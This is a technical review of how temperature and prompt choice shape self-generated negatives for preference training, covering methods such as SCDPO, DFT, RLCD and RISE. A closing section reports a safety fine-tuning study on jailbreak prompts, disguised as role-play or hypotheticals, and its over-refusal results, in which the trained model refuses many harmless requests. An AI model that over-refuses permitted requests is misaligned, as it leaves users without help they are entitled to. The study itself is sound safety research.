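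Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *InCo-DPO*. A stronger model writes the first few tokens of each response, the model being trained finishes it, and a reward model picks the best and worst of five. When T was too low, the gap in reward between the best and worst responses was small and the model learned too little. When T was too high, the responses became less typical of the model being trained. Wang and colleagues used a lower T for these responses (0.6) than for those the model wrote entirely by itself (0.8), because the stronger model's opening already makes a response less typical.

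When the good and bad responses come from the same pool of samples, the samples still need to vary, even if their answers are checked. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer worked, using screenshots from before and after it. It samples five judgements at T = 0.8, removes duplicates and pairs those that give the correct verdict with up to two that give the opposite one. From 880 inputs it got 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced none. Some of those had disputed labels or badly formatted samples, but an input also drops out when all the usable verdicts agree.

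A lower temperature would make such agreement more common. Suppose the model reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Five samples then include at least one wrong verdict 67% of the time. If the verdict is a single token, halving the temperature raises the 80% to 94% and lowers the chance of at least one wrong verdict among five samples to 26%.

### Raising the temperature partway through

Developers can also use temperature to cause mistakes deliberately. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, wanted negatives for mathematics that go wrong at a known step. Their method, SCDPO, works as follows:

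1. Take a solution by the model that reaches the correct answer, and cut it off after a randomly chosen step.
2. Let the model continue from there at T = 1.1, and raise T by 0.05 with each further step, up to 1.4.
3. Repeat until a continuation ends in a wrong answer, and use that continuation as the negative.
4. Run DPO with the rest of the correct solution as the chosen response, applying the loss only to the steps after the cut.

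The gradual rise matters because when Lu and colleagues switched straight to a high temperature and kept it there, errors accumulated and the model could produce garbled strings, which contain no reasoning mistake to learn from. In the example with 32,000 senseless tokens, going from T = 1.1 to 1.4 raises their combined probability about elevenfold, so reaching high temperatures only late and briefly does much less damage.

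SCDPO mixes these pairs with ordinary ones, in which the model writes both solutions from the beginning at T = 1. The table compares SCDPO with DPO on a similar number of ordinary pairs.

| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SCDPO | MATH, DPO | MATH, SCDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, solutions with code | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
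| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

SCDPO leads in all eight comparisons, although four of the leads are under one point. Temperature may not be the reason, because the two responses in an SCDPO pair also share their opening steps. The update therefore falls on the part of the solution that contains the error, whereas ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. Sampling continuations at T = 1 from the same cuts would separate the two effects, but wrong continuations would take longer to collect, because a model that is halfway through a correct solution usually finishes it correctly.

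A drawback of the higher temperature is that it produces some mistakes the model would seldom make at an ordinary temperature. Even if these mistakes look plausible, they are easier negatives in the sense that the model already assigns them low probability.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model write down what it intends to say before it writes the response, with a separate temperature for each step. In a test on instruction tuning with DPO, a higher temperature for the intent than for the response gave a higher reward than equal temperatures at the same level of variety, by over 25% at some levels. On another benchmark, raising the intent temperature above the response temperature made no difference. The method puts the randomness into the choice of content, where it is less likely to garble the text, but the test didn't measure how useful the responses were as negatives.

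### Task difficulty and the number of samples

The best temperature also depends on the task and on how many samples a developer can draw. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* for four models with up to 20 billion parameters. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and counted a question as solved if at least one of K answers was correct. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems that Mistral-7B-Instruct solved, excluding those it almost never solved at any temperature.

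| T | 1 answer | 16 answers | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 81.4 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 82.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 58.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The best temperature is 0.3 with one answer, 0.8 with 16, and 0.9 with 256, where the score is 82.2%. At T = 0.1, going from one answer to 16 adds less than nine points, because most of the extra answers repeat what the model has already tried.

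*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found the same pattern on mathematics problems. Higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but produced fewer duplicates, and some higher temperatures did better than ordinary sampling once many answers were sampled. When the temperature was too high, the answers were so poor that sampling more of them never made up the difference.

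Orly and colleagues found that the chance of answering a given question correctly almost always has one peak as the temperature rises. The chance starts at 100% and falls if greedy decoding solves the question; otherwise it starts at 0%, rises to a peak and then falls. Harder questions tended to peak at higher temperatures, but not always. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average peak temperature rose with difficulty for three models and fell slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 1.14 to 0.99. These averages leave out questions that peak near temperature zero.

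The rise was steepest on Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what people believe others believe. For Qwen3-8B, the average peak rose from 1.89 to 3.19. Some of this increase may come from guessing. Each question lists 15 options, and the first valid option in the response counts as the answer, so even a nearly random response is sometimes right.

Despite this variation, Orly and colleagues found little benefit in mixing temperatures when the goal is to find correct answers. The best mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for some values of K, but a single temperature chosen to suit K recovered most of that gain. They explain this partly by noting that only questions of a certain difficulty matter for a given K, because the model solves much easier ones at almost any reasonable temperature and fails on much harder ones regardless.

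The best temperature for sampling negatives could differ from the best one for sampling correct answers, since the aim is to find mistakes. A low temperature suits prompts that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, because it reproduces the model's habitual mistakes, which training should discourage. If the greedy answer is right, however, a low temperature fills the training set with false negatives (correct answers labeled as bad) unless somebody checks them.

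Raising T to an ordinary level doesn't solve the problem of false negatives either. In the table, the share of single answers that are correct hardly changes between T = 0.1 and 0.8. For Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, it is 58.5% at T = 0.1 and 57.3% at T = 1.0. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it rises from 34.4% to 40.2%. At these temperatures, changing T affects which mistakes appear and how varied they are, but has little effect on how many of the samples are mistakes.

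## How the choice of prompt changes the bad responses

The prompt can greatly change how many of a model's samples are mistakes, while sampling temperature barely changes this within its ordinary range. When generating negatives, a developer chooses which tasks to use and what text to put around them, such as an instruction to answer badly.

### Four prompts in DFT

Guo and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the pretrained Mistral-7B for negatives. In the simplest, the prompt is only the question, such as "Which animal has two hands, a hyrax or a dog?" The second puts the question in the chat template used in fine-tuning, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The other two add a system message to the template. One message is an instruction to answer truthfully without inventing facts, and the other is "You are an unhelpful assistant."

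| Prompt used to generate negatives | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| (SFT, no negatives) | 61.79 |
| Question alone | 62.34 |
| Chat template | 62.44 |
| Chat template, helpful system message | 62.35 |
| Chat template, unhelpful system message | 62.84 |

The first three prompts score within 0.1 points of one another, and the adversarial message scores 0.4 points higher than the best of them. That 0.4-point difference is about one standard error for a difference between two of these averages. The adversarial run was also the paper's main run, so if Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and loss temperature on it and reused those settings for the other prompts, the comparison favours it. More than half of DFT's gain over SFT remains without any adversarial message.

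Guo and colleagues conclude that the adversarial message tends to produce more challenging negatives. They infer this from the final score, but the score would also rise if the message only made good answers rarer among the negatives, which was their original reason for wanting such a message. That explanation is nearly the opposite of their conclusion, because it means the negatives are lower in quality and therefore easier, if difficulty is judged by quality.

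The helpful system message provides weak evidence that false negatives did little damage. Asking for truthful answers should have made false negatives more common, and the score should have fallen if they did much damage, but it hardly changed. The evidence is weak because the message may have had little effect on the samples. A pretrained model has not learned to obey system messages, so it treats the message as the first line of a document to continue.

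### One prompt to generate, another to train

The model writes the negative y′ in response to x̄, a prompt that includes the adversarial message, but training lowers the probability of y′ as an answer to the plain prompt x. The model might never have given that answer to x. Suppose it replies "Work it out yourself" 10% of the time with the message and 0.01% of the time without it. Training against this reply then corrects behavior that was already rare without the message.

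The full version of DFT partly allows for this. At the start of training, with the loss temperature τ at 1, the importance weight of a negative is

r = P₀(y′ | x) / P₀(y′ | x̄)

where P₀ is the base model. For "Work it out yourself", r is 0.001. DFT then divides by its running estimate, which starts at 1 and keeps 15% of its old value in the main run. With one negative per update, the push on that negative has weight r / (0.15 + 0.85r), which is less than 0.01 here and 1 for a reply that is equally likely under both prompts.

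To find how much of the push a reply receives overall, we multiply this weight by the chance of sampling the reply. Write P for its probability under the plain prompt and Q for its probability under the adversarial one. At a sampling temperature of 1, the result is

1 / (0.15/P + 0.85/Q)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is large only if both P and Q are large. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a problem:

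| Reply | Probability, plain prompt | Probability, adversarial prompt | Share of DFT's downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| Common mistake | 49% | 40% | 70% |
| "Work it out yourself" | 1% | 50% | 10% |

If the negatives came from the plain prompt, half of the downward push in training would fall on the correct answer. If they came from the adversarial prompt without DFT's weights, half would fall on a reply that the model seldom gives. When DFT weights the adversarial negatives, most of the push falls on the common mistake, so an adversarial message could help.

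The importance weights work less well for long responses, because they depend on the probability of the whole response. If the message raises the log probability of each token in a 200-token response by just 0.05, r is about 1 in 22,000, and that negative has almost no effect on the DFT update. If this happens to all the negatives for a prompt, the update is little more than SFT. In DFT2, which has no importance weights, a difference of 0.05 per token at τ = 0.3 lowers the weight of one negative relative to another by only 15%.

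DPO and SPIN make no such correction, so a negative that the model would almost never produce from the plain prompt starts with the same weight as any other and can cause the squeezing effect.

The mismatch makes a negative too easy when the message changes the manner of the reply, for instance by making it rude, evasive or off topic. It does little harm when the message only makes the model's ordinary mistakes more frequent. A chat model that follows instructions well is probably more likely than the pretrained Mistral-7B to produce negatives that are too easy.

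Two measurements would show which case applies: the average log probability per token of each negative under the plain prompt, compared with that of ordinary samples and chosen responses, and the share of negatives that a judge rates as good as the chosen response. If the adversarial message lowers this share without lowering the log probability, the negatives are reliably bad and still hard. Measuring the log probability would require little extra computation, because DFT already computes the probabilities during training.

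Guo and colleagues published one comparison of log probabilities. After one pass of training, the samples used as negatives had higher average log probabilities than nearly random text generated at a very high temperature. The negatives were therefore not gibberish, but this result does not compare the four prompts.

### Opposed prompts for both responses

Asking a model for bad responses is older than DFT. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) generates both responses in a pair from altered prompts. A short description before the model's reply calls for, say, a harmless response in one prompt and a harmful one in the other. The two prompts differ in as few words as possible, so that the responses differ in harmfulness and little else. The response to the favourable prompt automatically becomes the chosen one.

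In DFT, a model can learn to tell the dataset's responses from the negatives by style. RLCD removes this weakness because both responses come from the same model and nearly the same prompt.

RLCD also differs by training a preference model on the pairs. This model then scores the language model's new responses during reinforcement learning, so training never directly lowers the probability of a particular harmful response under the plain prompt. The mismatch instead affects the preference model, which is trained on deliberately contrasting responses but must score ordinary ones.

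RLAIF, the method Yang and colleagues wanted to improve on, samples two responses to the same prompt and has a language model judge which is better. The two responses are often so close in quality that the labels are mostly noise. The pairs in RLCD are easier, but their labels are more accurate. To test the labels separately, Yang and colleagues also had the language model relabel RLCD's pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained with RLCD. The model being aligned was always LLaMA-7B, and either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote and labelled the pairs.

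| Task | 7B, against RLAIF | 7B, against relabelled pairs | 30B, against RLAIF | 30B, against relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 86.3% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 88.8% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

The small model was much better at writing a good and a bad response on request than at judging which of two responses was better. With the larger model, this advantage nearly disappeared for helpfulness and reversed for outlines, although human raters still slightly preferred RLCD's outlines to RLAIF's. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a good enough judge, a developer could do the reverse of RLCD and make the two responses more similar to create harder pairs.

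RLCD's labels were not especially accurate. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, the preference model trained on the 7B pairs matched their labels 52.4% of the time, slightly above chance, compared with 35.6% for RLAIF's. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the favourable prompt in an opposed pair doesn't always give the better response, because models understand instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. Its method, DLMA, has the model score both responses, again using a pair of opposed prompts, before training on them with DPO.

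### A good answer to a different question

A model can also produce a bad response by answering a different question well. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a question normally, then write a closely related question with a different meaning and answer that one well. They use the second answer as the bad response to the original question. For example, if the original question is "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?", the altered one might be "Which is smaller, 9.11 or 9.9?"

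An answer to an altered version of the question is fluent and careful, so a reader can't tell from its tone that it is the bad one and has to compare it with the original question. If the altered question is too close to the original, the answer may suit both.

In the most direct comparison of two prompts for bad responses, Wang and colleagues compared this method with asking for a bad response. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on pairs from each method to judge other models' responses, then tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The judge scored 75.4 before training, 80.7 after training with bad responses written on request and 83.8 after training with answers to altered questions.

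The result may not apply to training a chat model. A judge model has to learn to recognize fluent responses that don't answer the question, but in Jin and colleagues' test on GSM8K, responses to related problems were among the less useful negatives for training a model to write answers.

This work also differs from training on self-generated negatives in two other ways. A version of Mixtral wrote the responses, rather than the model being trained. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair whose label matched none of 15 sampled judgements. This filter probably removes some false negatives, but also some correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the current judge.

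### Small errors in a correct solution

In mathematics, a prompt can control exactly where a response goes wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that slips such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms made up about 75% of the errors of Qwen2-7B, an open model. Their method, RISE, has the model put such slips into its own correct work:

1. Sample five solutions to a problem, and pick one that reaches the correct answer and one that doesn't. These form an ordinary pair.
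2. For each step of the correct solution, prompt the same model to insert an error of a given type by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens.
3. Discard edited steps that differ too much from the original.
4. Run DPO on the ordinary pair and on one or more pairs of an original step and its edited version.

Each edit changes only about ten tokens, so the generating prompt can make only those tokens improbable, and most of the step remains as probable as before. The update also applies almost entirely to the error, as in the 9.11 and 9.9 example.

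| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | MATH, Qwen2-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

In the RISE experiments, errors the model was prompted to write were about as useful for training as errors it made by itself, and using both worked best. Some of the combined gain may come from having more pairs, since removing either kind also shrinks the training set. But the model seems to learn different things from each kind. When GPT-4o classified the remaining errors on MATH, RISE had reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, while DPO on ordinary pairs had not. At 72 billion parameters, the gain on MATH over the original Qwen2 model was only one point.

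RISE also tests variety more directly than experiments that only add samples. When Xu and colleagues made one type of error dominate the edited pairs, Qwen2-7B scored between 58.6 and 59.0 on MATH, compared with 59.9 for a random mix of errors. These differences are one to two standard errors, which is modest evidence that varied mistakes help. Qwen2-7B did best with one edited pair per problem, while Llama-3.1-8B, whose solutions have about three more steps, did best with three.

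RISE adds an SFT loss whenever the chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the starting model, to guard against likelihood displacement. Removing this loss lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so displacement was a mild problem here.

### Toxic paraphrases and false passages

*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) applies a similar idea to toxic language. A model paraphrases an acceptable sentence several times normally and several times "in a very toxic way". One example contrasts "The essay is total garbage" with "The essay should be improved." The paraphrases keep the meaning, so the model being trained has to learn the difference in tone instead of avoiding the subject.

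A version of Vicuna-13B without safety training wrote these negatives, because a safety-trained model may refuse to write toxic text. The models being trained included Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, so the negatives are not self-generated, and the mismatch is between two models as well as two prompts.

The loss uses perplexity, φ, which is e raised to the negative average log probability per token, so text with lower perplexity is more likely under the model. Each paraphrase is compared with c, the average perplexity of the acceptable ones, using a similarity of exp(−|φ − c|). The loss falls as acceptable paraphrases get closer to c and toxic ones get further from it. Klein and Nabi want toxic text to become less likely, but the formula depends only on the size of the gap between φ and c. If c is 20 and a toxic paraphrase starts at 18, lowering its perplexity to 15 widens the gap but makes the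 toxic text more likely. The formula's temperature cannot correct this, because it multiplies every similarity equally and cancels out.

Klein and Nabi report much less toxic output, with little loss of performance on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. This result supports the combination of data and loss as a whole, but does not show how much the adversarial prompt contributes.

Prompted negatives have done worse in text retrieval, where they are compared with strong negatives mined from real passages. Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, gave language models a query and its correct passage and asked for five passages that seem relevant but don't answer the query. He trained a small retriever on either these or real passages found by search, then scored its rankings on ten datasets, with 1 being perfect. The retriever averaged 0.292 when trained with prompted negatives,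 0.359 with passages from keyword search, and 0.366 with passages picked by a neural model.

Larger generators did not reliably help. Negatives from a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.282, those from an 8-billion-parameter model 0.247, and those from a 30-billion-parameter model 0.290. Adding all the prompted negatives to the keyword-search ones lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.343.

Sinha attributes the poor results to how closely nearly all the generated passages resembled the correct passage. Some may have been false negatives. The mined passages varied widely in similarity. The prompt asked for hard negatives, and the model produced ones that were too hard and varied too little. DFT's adversarial message may instead produce negatives that are too easy.

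Developers still use such prompts. *ATIR* (2026), which covers retrieval from mixed audio and text, prompts a model to write one passage that stays on the topic of the query but changes key facts, names, dates or numbers. These changes make it clearer why the passage is wrong, but a retriever compares only overall vectors and may be unable to distinguish a true date from a false one.

### Hard prompts and easy prompts

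The second choice is which tasks to include. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of prompt difficulty using UltraFeedback prompts. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and treated a low average score as a sign of difficulty. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt and ran DPO with the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

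| Prompts used | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Equal number of easier prompts | 29.5 | 28.6 | 34.8 |

Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts helped all three models, but it helped Tülu and Mistral less than training on the same number of easier prompts. Both improved slightly when the hardest quarter was left out of the full dataset. They improved more when trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts, which raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.4 with the full dataset to 38.9, and Mistral's from 29.2 to 31.4. The size of this gain is uncertain, because Xiao and colleagues tried several percentages on the same test. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the gains were 1.3 and 1.9 points, respectively.

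Picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five didn't help, though one possible explanation for the gap is that the best of five responses to a hard prompt is still poor. Taking the chosen response from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.4 in one setting, the same as the full dataset, but only 26.1 in another. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit is what the model can learn, which fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the three models, showed no gap.

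Average reward is closely related to difficulty, since GPT-4o's difficulty ratings put sampled prompts in the same quarter as average reward did more than 85% of the time. But a reward model may also give low scores to tasks whose correct answer is short or dull, whatever their difficulty. Tülu's replies were about 30% shorter after training on the hardest quarter than after training on easier prompts, so the two sets may have taught different styles.

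The advantage of easy prompts also depends on having a reward model to choose the negative. SPIN and DFT don't use one, and their false negatives cluster on easy prompts, so the easiest prompts could be the worst for them.

When answers are simply right or wrong, both extremes are a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that K samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

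1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

A problem yields a training pair only if the model's samples include both a correct and an incorrect response. With five samples, the chance of this is 94% for a problem the model solves half the time and 10% for one it solves 2% of the time. With 20 samples, the figures are nearly 100% and 33%. Drawing more samples therefore adds mostly very easy or very hard problems. In RISE, Xu and colleagues found that more sampling attempts gave them pairs for more problems but produced worse models. They suspect that the added problems were ones the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

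### Safety training on prompts the model fails

Hard prompts have given better results in safety training, though with a drawback. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had the model they wanted to train respond 64 times to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical case. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful, and the researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by its share of harmful responses. They removed prompts that produced only harmful responses or none, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

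For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues then ran SFT on one of the model's own harmless responses, picked at random. Because the training used no bad responses, the experiment tests the choice of prompts, not the choice of negatives. They kept the jailbreak in the training prompt, so the model was trained in the same context in which it had failed.

| Prompts used | Jailbreaks that succeed | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
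|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse almost anything that looked like one. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised these refusals by only 8 to 10 points, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers, reversed much of the increase. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, showed the same pattern.

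The benefit of choosing the hardest prompts is less clear when refusals of harmless requests are also counted. In the mixed runs, using the hardest half of the jailbreak prompts cut successful jailbreaks from 7.9% to 5.1%, but raised refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks from 30.0% to 49.0%. A developer might get a similar result from randomly chosen jailbreaks by adding fewer harmless prompts, but Gupta and colleagues tested only a one-to-one mix of the two.

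The method also generates many negatives that it never uses. The model answered each remaining prompt with at least one response that at least two of the three judges called harmful. These negatives would avoid the mismatch between prompts and most of the uncertainty about quality. But using them in DPO would probably not fix the excess refusals, because pairs with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the negative still reward refusing. The harmless prompts would need their own pairs, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and an unnecessary refusal as the negative.
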